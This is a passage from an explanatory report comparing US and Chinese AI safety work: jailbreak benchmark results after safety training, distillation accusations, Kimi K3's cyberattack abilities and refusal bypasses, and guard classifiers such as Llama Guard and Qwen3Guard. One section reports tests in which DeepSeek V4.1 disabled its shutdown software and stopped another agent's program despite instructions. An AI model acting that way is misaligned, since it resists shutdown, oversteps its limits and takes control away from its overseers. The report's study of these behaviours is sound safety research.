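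Suppose a harmless request looks like a jailbreak, and the model samples eight safe answers, six of which help and two of which refuse. If only S counted, all eight would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from them. With C included, the helpful answers score 1 and the refusals 0, so GRPO discourages needless refusals in the same way it discourages wrong answers in mathematics. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each helpful answer an advantage of +0.58 and each refusal an advantage of −1.73.

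Zheng and colleagues tested the loop on models including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Ministral-3-14B from the French company Mistral. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after training. The training did not use H-CoT, which hijacks a model's reasoning about safety, or X-Teaming, in which AI agents adapt an attack over several messages.

| Test | Qwen | Ministral | DeepSeek |
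|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 11.1% → 0.5% | 85.2% → 2.6% | 35.2% → 0.7% |
| HarmBench | 3.8% → 0.0% | 53.5% → 3.0% | 33.3% → 2.0% |
| H-CoT | 72.0% → 4.0% | 98.0% → 18.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% |
| X-Teaming | 80.5% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 27.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 96.0% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 83.8% → 86.9% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 87.4% → 88.4% |

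The gains on attacks absent from training are the most impressive, because they suggest the models learned more than the wording of particular jailbreaks. For comparison, X-Teaming succeeded 57% to 85% of the time against four leading models (GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Ministral's scores fell the most, by 5 points on science and 3 on a broad knowledge test.

These results show that GRPO can be part of effective safety training for a European model as well as Chinese ones. They are for the whole loop, including the choice of attacks and the SFT before GRPO, so they don't show how much GRPO contributed.

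ReSI draws on work from both countries, but it is only loosely linked to deliberative alignment. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper and STAR-1 as related work. SInternal, one method in ReSI's pool, trains a model to criticize its own answers using written safety specifications, which resembles OpenAI's approach, but Zheng and colleagues don't present it as a version of deliberative alignment.

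### Whether the methods reached commercial models

None of these papers documents a commercial Chinese developer using deliberative alignment in a released product. RealSafe-R1 comes closest, since some of its authors worked at RealAI and its weights are public, but the paper describes a research model. Shanghai AI Laboratory further trained models that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already released, which is not evidence that either company adopted the laboratory's methods.

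Companies also can't freely reuse the data. Wang and colleagues released STAR-1 for non-commercial research, and the prompts RealSafe-R1 took from PKU-SafeRLHF have a similar restriction. A company could still follow either procedure with its own prompts and policies.

DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 only partly resembles OpenAI's. DeepSeek's safety guidelines shaped the labels for its reward model, but the recipe doesn't describe teaching R1 the text of those guidelines. The written standards in DeepSeek's filter are closer to OpenAI's policies, but they apply only to live traffic. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, so it had little time to copy the method.

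The newer models' behaviour doesn't settle the question. Before ReSI's training, HarmBench requests succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B 3.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen had clearly learned to refuse most plain harmful requests, but many kinds of refusal training could have taught it that. A model that cited a detailed content policy in its reasoning would be stronger evidence, though it could have learned to do this from another model's outputs.

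## Chinese models said to be trained on Claude and GPT outputs

A Chinese model could also have learned to refuse harmful requests by being trained on a US model's answers. Anthropic and the US government say that several leading Chinese labs trained on such answers on a large scale and without permission. These labs would have had only the answers, without the written rules, safety data and reward models behind them, whereas the borrowers in the earlier cases worked from published papers, data or weights.

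### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts.

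| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers against rubrics, "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning (working through many steps with software tools), coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

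Anthropic says it attributed the traffic with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence sounds strong, but Anthropic's post doesn't include the logs. The company also used the accusations to argue for US export controls on chips, which it already supported.

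Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of about 28.8 million exchanges, Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that all these counts are the provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The table shows what the agencies believe five of the companies extracted.

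| Company | Chinese models named | US model families named | Abilities listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, rule-driven tasks, agentic functions, question answering, coaching and assistance, creative and professional writing, "functional creation", SFT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | SFT, reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics |
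| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation, combining training methods |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude, Gemini | Written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, SFT, software engineering |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude, GPT | Coding, agentic functions |

The sixth company is Z.AI, maker of the GLM models, which the agencies accuse of distilling billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data.

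None of the abilities in the table is a safety behaviour. A few, especially assistance and customer service, are broad enough that training on them could teach some refusals, because people sometimes ask a general assistant for things it declines to do. The table also lists SFT and reinforcement learning, which are training methods, but it doesn't show what the labs used them to teach.

Anthropic's account of DeepSeek contains the closest thing to a safety behaviour. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Rager and colleagues' audit showed that Claude doesn't normally avoid such topics. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used Claude to help enforce a Chinese rule, which is different from inheriting Claude's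 own refusals.

DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written rubrics. A rubric can include rules about harm, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any of DeepSeek's did.

### A problem with the dates

The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 models came out. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

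The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole model families, since DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025. If so, most of the list concerns the updates and is not evidence about the original R1. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to be used in training the original R1.

### The Chinese reply and ByteDance's reported ban

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies over it. The reply rejects the accusations but also defends distillation,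 so it leaves open what the companies did.

The ministry had claimed in July that many US AI companies distil Chinese models. Published recipes partly support this claim, since Microsoft and Ai2 both trained models on R1's answers. However, DeepSeek had released R1 openly, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese labs broke its terms of service. SCSP considers authorization the key distinction, but authorization makes little difference to safety, because a student model learns the same things from a teacher's answers whether or not its developer had permission to use them.

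Neither Anthropic nor the agencies accuse ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan's only source for this is a news outlet, The Information. If the ban held, ByteDance's models would be a useful comparison, because their refusals could not come from deliberate distillation of Claude or GPT.

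### Would distillation copy the safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies build, so dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections "stripped out entirely". It bases this claim on reasoning about how distillation works and reports no test of it. A distilled model is directly trained to refuse only when the teacher outputs it learns from include refusals, so whether the safeguards carry over depends largely on what the labs asked Claude.

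The alleged campaigns seem to have used mostly harmless prompts. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks ordinary, and Anthropic noticed the pattern only because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted coding and tool use, which seldom call for a refusal.

With so many exchanges, though, even a low refusal rate would produce many refusals. The table shows how many each company would have collected at two hypothetical rates.

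| Company | Exchanges | Refusals at 1 in 1,000 | Refusals at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28,800 | 288,000 |

Yong and Bach restored most of s1.1-7B's refusals with only 50 safety examples, so even the smallest number here might have some effect. But those 50 made up about 5% of that model's training set. Refusals would be a much smaller share of a coding set and would mostly concern malware and similar requests. A lab that wanted working code would also probably discard them as failed answers.

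The argument is stronger for safeguards outside the model. US developers also screen traffic with separate filters, which a lab doesn't get by collecting Claude's answers. The lab may not get Claude's refusals either. Moonshot AI explains in the benchmark notes to *Kimi K3* (2026) that when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy, Anthropic's coding tool automatically passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A lab recording answers through that tool could therefore get an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5's refusal.

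"Retain" is slightly misleading, because the student never had Claude's safeguards. It can lose any refusal training of its own, as the s1.1 models did, and its developer can add safety training afterwards. So Anthropic's reasoning makes it likely that coding answers alone would teach a model little about refusing, but it isn't enough to predict how a finished Chinese model will behave. Measuring the effect of distillation would require training two versions of the same student, one with Claude's answers and one without, and giving both the same harmful requests.

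### Kimi K3

The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data. If they are right, the Kimi models show what safety behavior can result from training on GPT and Claude outputs.

Moonshot built safety training for K2. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, describes safety prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. People wrote the first prompts, on risks such as violence and fraud, and an attacking model then developed them into jailbreaks. So a lab accused of distillation may still do its own work on refusals.

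Moonshot AI launched K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights later that month. The launch post covers coding, office work and research at length but describes no safety training and no test on harmful requests. The closest it comes is listing "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intent is unclear, and Moonshot advises developers to write stricter limits into their instructions.

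A 47-page technical report followed. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, describes K3's post-training recipe as SFT, then reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, then on-policy distillation to merge them. The notes mention an evaluation of K3's hacking ability but no safety training. An outline this short could easily omit a safety stage, so this is weak evidence that Moonshot had none.

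The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that K3 would help with cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and to attack a simulated company network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either task.

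The institutes turned off the US models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure their full abilities, so these results don't show that K3 is less likely than Claude or GPT to refuse cyberattack tasks. That step suggests that part of the US models' protection against cyber misuse is in the surrounding system, which distillation can't copy.

K3 was also much less capable than the leading US models, scoring 32% on the exploit test while they averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). The Decoder says in its headline that distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that US safeguards withhold exploit code, so a student model trained on the remaining answers gets few good examples. The safeguards would then make the student less skilled at hacking but no more likely to refuse. Moonshot's data or computing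 budget could also explain the gap, and K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot's own service adds a filter that doesn't come with the weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compares K3 on that service with the official weights on another company's servers, which have no such filter. But Agarwal ran the first version with reasoning on and the second with it off, so any difference between them could come from the reasoning and not the filter. This is a real possibility because the R1-distilled models became much safer without reasoning.

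### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced a safety measure with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

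K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still outscored its predecessor, so the filtering reduced the gain in hacking ability between models but did not eliminate it.

The filtering may not have affected all of the model's knowledge of hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the changes in post-training. If so, it still had whatever K3 had learned about software flaws from its original pre-training data.

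For open-weight models, removing training data can be a more durable protection than refusal training. It makes the model less able to help, and restoring a missing skill takes suitable training data, not just a way around a refusal.

About a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that included a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot had almost certainly begun training both versions by then, so the proposal probably didn't prompt the measure, although the company may have expected such rules.

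K3.1 Pro also refuses most openly harmful requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested it for the US non-profit FAR.AI. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but its refusals were not robust.

The 0.3% figure counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's claim. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, K3.1 Pro still refused nearly all direct requests in some of the most dangerous areas. It is less clear that Moonshot improved refusals between K3 and K3.1 Pro, because the government institutes had K3 carry out hacking tasks as an agent in a test environment, while FAR.AI asked K3.1 Pro directly for harmful help. A model can easily treat the two kinds of request differently.

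### DeepSeek's models after R1

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next main series, contains less about safety than the company's paper on R1. Its account of post-training mentions no harmful prompts, refusals or safety rewards. Its published tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and agentic work, but not safety.

The new recipe also changes where safety training could go. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then merges more than ten of them into one model by minimizing

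L = Σ w_i D(π ‖ π_i)

where π is the final model, π_i is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the final model's probabilities are from the specialist's on text that the final model has written.

Training on a harmful request could make the model refuse more often or comply more often, depending on which specialist scores it. As a simplified example, suppose the model can only comply with a request for malware or refuse it, and complies 20% of the time. Compared with a specialist that complies 1% of the time, D is 0.43, and training lowers it by making the model refuse more often. Compared with a coding specialist that complies 90% of the time, D is 1.36, and training lowers it by making the model comply more often. The report names only some of the specialists, and none of those is a safety specialist.

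DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that give each answer a single score, the type it had used for R1's safety training. For V4, the model being trained judges answers itself, using written rubrics. The rubrics could contain rules about harm, but the report includes no examples.

V4 had learned to refuse some requests, since about two-thirds of HarmBench requests failed against V4-Flash even before Zheng and colleagues retrained it. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on refusals without reporting it. V4 may also have learned some refusals from web pages that quote other chatbots, or from other models' answers if the distillation accusations are true.

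Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a newer version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group ran 34 evaluations of the model as an agent to see whether it would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

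Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

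The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model usually obeys a clear safety instruction but doesn't reliably hold back without one. Fangcun's researchers attributed the failures to the model's drive to finish the job. Moonshot described something similar in K3 and attributed it to training on long, difficult tasks. DeepSeek also trained V4 on long agentic tasks, so the same explanation is plausible.

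Fangcun had no funding or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its results more credible than a developer's own. It tested the model through DeepSeek's public service, so any filter there could have affected the results, and it warned that the model often seemed to recognize the tests. The evaluations concern the model's conduct as an agent, so they don't show whether V4.1 refuses more harmful requests than V4-Flash did.

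### Inherited or built by the developer

Moonshot's removal of cyber data is the clearest case of a safeguard that the developer built itself. The company describes the change and compares versions with and without it, and distilling Claude couldn't have produced that change. Refusals on Chinese political topics must also serve a local purpose, even if some of the wording of DeepSeek's refusals came from Claude.

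The source of ordinary refusals is harder to establish. A Kimi refusal that resembles Claude's could come from Claude's answers, from refusals quoted on the web, or from safety datasets published by Anthropic, Peking University and Ai2. US and Chinese developers also agree on many of the requests a model should decline, so they can reach similar results independently. SCSP notes a similar problem with capabilities, where benchmark scores alone can't separate Chinese labs' own progress from gains due to distillation.

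On current evidence, Kimi's refusals more likely come mainly from Moonshot's own training than from other models' outputs. Moonshot has described safety training for K2, and none of the abilities that Anthropic or the agencies say it extracted is a safety behaviour. But the evidence for K3.1 Pro is indirect.

Borderline requests that Claude and GPT handle differently would make a better test. If K2 learned its refusals from GPT-4o and K3 learned them from Claude Fable 5, K2 should respond to these requests more like GPT-4o and K3 more like Claude. Moonshot would have no obvious reason to change its own rules in that way. Moonshot could answer the question more directly by testing its models before and after its own safety training.

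Anthropic could test part of its claim by counting, in records it already has, how many of the 16 million exchanges contained harmful requests and how many of those Claude refused. If there were almost no refusals, the Chinese models must have learned to refuse from another source. If one of the labs had sent harmful requests in bulk and kept Claude's refusals, that would be the first direct evidence that a Chinese developer had set out to copy a US model's safety behaviour.

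## Harm classifiers and red-team test sets in the US and China

Developers in both countries publish harm classifiers and red-team tests, which makes these easier to trace across borders than refusals learned from another model's answers. The best-known US classifier is Meta's Llama Guard, and its closest Chinese counterpart is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Both are language models with downloadable weights, retrained to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

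### How Meta built Llama Guard

Meta built the first version of its Llama Guard classifier from Anthropic's harmlessness data (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It kept the opening prompts and had a Llama model write new answers, some compliant and some refusing. Peking University had done much the same for BeaverTails a few months earlier. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. A little over half of the prompts were safe and 3,915 concerned criminal planning, but only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. Meta fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) on three-quarters of these pairs.

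The classifier takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories (originally six) as input. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. In some training examples, Meta removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This trained the classifier to apply whatever list it is given, so a developer can substitute other categories. The probability of the first output word also gives a continuous score, which a developer can use to make the filter stricter or looser.

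Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). The model has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text. Thirteen of its 14 categories follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added the other for attacks on code-running tools.

Llama Guard 4's training data probably still includes prompts from Anthropic. Meta's model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, says that Meta reused data from Llama Guard 3, and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* traces part of that data to Anthropic's HH-RLHF. However, *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark paper, lists only in-house training data for Llama Guard 4.

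### How Alibaba built Qwen3Guard

Alibaba used far more data, with 1.19 million samples, about 27% in Chinese and 22% in English, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote many of the prompts, some in matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Alibaba's finished assistants rarely produced harmful answers, so the team generated them with a base model that had no refusal training. It also collected reasoning from R1 and its distilled models to train the classifier to label reasoning as well as answers. The team labeled the samples by combining votes from several Qwen models.

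Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team split the data in half, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half, and used each pair to label the other half. They labeled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe for Qwen classifiers, which may not be the cases that people disagree about. Developers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

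There are two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative version works like Llama Guard but also reports whether an answer is a refusal. The streaming version classifies each token as the assistant generates it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Training the streaming version required labels for individual tokens. For each unfinished answer, Alibaba had several models write continuations. If the generative version flagged at least 85% of them, and a larger Qwen model also classified the text so far as unsafe, Alibaba labeled every token from that point on as unsafe or controversial. In use, the classifier acts only after flagging two tokens in a row. In about 86% of 813 test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Its average accuracy is roughly two points below the generative version's.

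Llama Guard has no equivalent. A developer could run it repeatedly on an unfinished answer, but each check would reprocess all the text so far, so the total computation would rise quickly with length.

### The two category lists

The left column follows the definitions in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

| Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Violent | Shared |
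| Non-violent crimes | Non-violent illegal acts | Shared |
| Sex crimes; child exploitation; sexual content | Sexual content or sexual acts | Shared |
| Privacy | Personally identifiable information | Shared |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Shared |
| Intellectual property | Copyright violation | Shared, but Meta's is broader |
| Hate; defamation | Unethical acts | Partly shared; Alibaba's includes insults and any "immoral" content |
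| Elections (false information about voting) | Politically sensitive topics (false information about government actions, history or public figures) | Slight |
| Specialized advice (medical, legal, financial) | None | Meta only |
| Code interpreter abuse | None | Meta only |
| None | Jailbreak (prompts only) | Alibaba only |

Zhao and colleagues name no source for their categories, and the shared ones are too common to prove borrowing. The classifiers' instructions are better evidence. Meta and Alibaba both mark off the categories and the conversation with the same headings, and both tell the classifier to assess only the last message, with the verdict on the first line and the categories on the second. Some phrases are identical. Alibaba almost certainly adapted Meta's format, directly or through another classifier that used it, but wrote its own list of harms. The "controversial" label comes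 instead from a 2024 paper that Zhao and colleagues credit.

### Benchmark scores

Alibaba tested the classifiers using F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table uses Alibaba's results for the 8-billion-parameter generative version and gives averages except in the political rows.

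| Test sets | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 sets) | 79.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| English answers (7 sets) | 70.7 | 67.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Chinese prompts, general (2 sets) | 58.5 | 56.7 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Chinese answers, general (3 sets) | 73.6 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Chinese political prompts | 19.8 | 18.9 | 88.6 | 72.3 |
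| Chinese political answers | 28.0 | 22.9 | 90.4 | 85.3 |

Qwen3Guard beats both Llama Guards in every row, but Alibaba's headline figures exaggerate its lead. Alibaba reports an average of 90.0 on English prompts by taking the score of whichever mode did better on each test set. Operators of a real service wouldn't know in advance which mode to choose. In either fixed mode, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another multilingual classifier.

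The scores in the political rows reflect policy more than skill. Alibaba built that test itself, and Llama Guard has no category for most political content. A classifier that flagged every political prompt would score about 76, so Llama Guard's 19.8 means it let most of them through. Qwen3Guard scores lower in loose mode because it labels many of these prompts controversial rather than unsafe.

Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 on Meta's in-house English test set but worse on Alibaba's tests. On Meta's set, it caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, and its F1 was 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. Meta says it doesn't publish comparisons with competitors' classifiers because they usually follow different policies, an objection that also applies to Alibaba's comparison.

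Neither classifier works well for checking AI agents. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that, on records of whole agent tasks, Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 19.1 and Llama Guard 3 had 15.7.

### Classifiers as filters and rewards

Meta presents Llama Guard 4 mainly as a filter for live traffic, but researchers have also used Llama Guard in training. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used it to screen safety examples for R1's distilled models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia used a content-safety classifier to filter safety training answers for its own models.

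Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba used Qwen3Guard as the reward when training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on harmful prompts from Ai2's WildJailbreak with an algorithm related to GRPO. As Ai2 did for Olmo 3, they dropped prompts that gave no useful signal, in this case those whose eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe.

The first reward gave an answer 1 point if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. When the trained model was tested with reasoning on, Ai2's WildGuard rated 100% of its answers safe, up from 59.0%, but the model refused 95.2% of requests. If that rate covers the whole test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the model refused at least about half of the harmless ones. Every training prompt was harmful, so the model had lost no points by refusing.

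The second reward added a helpfulness score H from another model:

- min(−10, H) if the reasoning or answer is unsafe
- min(−5, H) if the answer is a refusal
- H otherwise

This penalizes refusals even when the request is harmful, which pushes the model towards safe answers that still offer some help. Refusals fell to 6.2%, and WildGuard rated 97.4% of answers safe. A larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, rated only 83.4% safe, but it had also rated fewer of the original model's answers safe than WildGuard had, at 43.8%. The improvement was just under 40 points by either judge's ratings. The model's score on GPQA, a science test, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

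In this experiment, the prompts and one of the outside judges came from the US, while Alibaba supplied the classifier used to assign rewards. The experiment doesn't show whether Alibaba trains its main Qwen models this way.

### One request under both lists

Suppose a user asks for a news article making the demonstrably false claim that the government deliberately caused last year's dam collapse. The request fits Qwen3Guard's political category but none of Llama Guard's categories, because "defamation" concerns living individuals and "elections" concerns voting.

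Suppose two developers both use Alibaba's second reward, one with Qwen3Guard and the other with Llama Guard plus a separate refusal detector. The model samples three answers, whose helpfulness scores are made up for this example. The advantages are calculated with the GRPO formula.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Reward, Qwen3Guard | Advantage | Reward, Llama Guard | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
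| Writes the false article | 2 | −10 | −1.19 | 2 | +0.86 |
| Refuses | −1 | −5 | −0.07 | −5 | −1.40 |
| Explains what investigators found | 1 | 1 | +1.26 | 1 | +0.54 |

Both developers could truthfully report using a safety classifier, even though the first developer's model learns to explain the findings and avoid writing the article, while the second's learns to write it.

This assumes that each classifier follows its written definitions. If Qwen3Guard labeled the article controversial instead of unsafe, the result would depend on how the developer treats that label. A request for personal medical advice could produce the opposite result, since Llama Guard's list of prohibited content includes specialized advice and Qwen3Guard's does not.

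### Guard models used across the border

Qwen3Guard's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, and some Western companies offer the classifier to others. Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the US non-profit Mozilla, supports it in a software library for developers, according to the documentation page *Qwen3Guard*. The French cloud company OVHcloud hosts two sizes of the model and includes a caution about its Chinese origin in *Safety first*. This availability isn't evidence that a US lab has trained a model with Qwen3Guard.

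Nvidia has a closer link to Chinese work. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained its Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B classifier on reasoning about harm written by Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3-32B. Nvidia did not adopt Qwen3Guard's categories. The classifier is built on Google's Gemma, and customers can supply their own safety rules.

Researchers also use classifiers from both countries together. *WRDO* (2026) scores answers from Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, and reports each classifier's results separately. Separate results make it easier to see when a finding depends on one country's definition of harm.

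Chinese developers have used US classifiers and their data. Alibaba used WildGuard as a judge, and Shanghai AI Laboratory trained SafeWork-R1's safety verifier partly on WildGuard samples.

### The tests Chinese developers report

Chinese developers rely heavily on US tests. DeepSeek reported R1's results on HarmBench and on Anthropic's red-team prompts. Shanghai AI Laboratory used HarmBench and StrongREJECT for SafeWork-R1, and the RealSafe-R1 paper also used StrongREJECT.

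Alibaba largely followed Ai2's set-up for WildGuard when testing Qwen3Guard in English. The test sets include HarmBench, ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Nvidia's two Aegis sets and Ai2's WildGuard test. Two others, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, come from Peking University.

Most of the Chinese-language tests are translations. Alibaba translated ToxicChat, the WildGuard test, XSTest and BeaverTails with its own model, and only the political set was built for Chinese concerns. A classifier that scores well on the translated sets works in Chinese, but it may still miss content that Chinese regulators prohibit.

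Safety policies can differ within the US as well as between countries, so how strict a classifier should be can depend on which US test set is used. Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Nvidia's first Aegis set, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set.

### What the Chinese standard requires

Chinese companies also need their own tests. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI services. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Peking University. The English translation is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

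The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern sensitive services such as medical information.

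| Item | Required figure |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
| General question bank | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Answers containing none of the 31 risks | At least 90%, in a sample of 1,000 or more questions |
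| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95%, in a sample of 300 or more |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5%, in a sample of 300 or more |

The standard calls for screening what users type and for filtering all training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. An appendix says classifiers should cover all 31 risks. Qwen3Guard's published categories fall short because none clearly covers trade secrets or unfair competition. Alibaba's newer YuFeng-XGuard accepts custom risk categories, according to *TRACE*, so a company could adapt it more easily.

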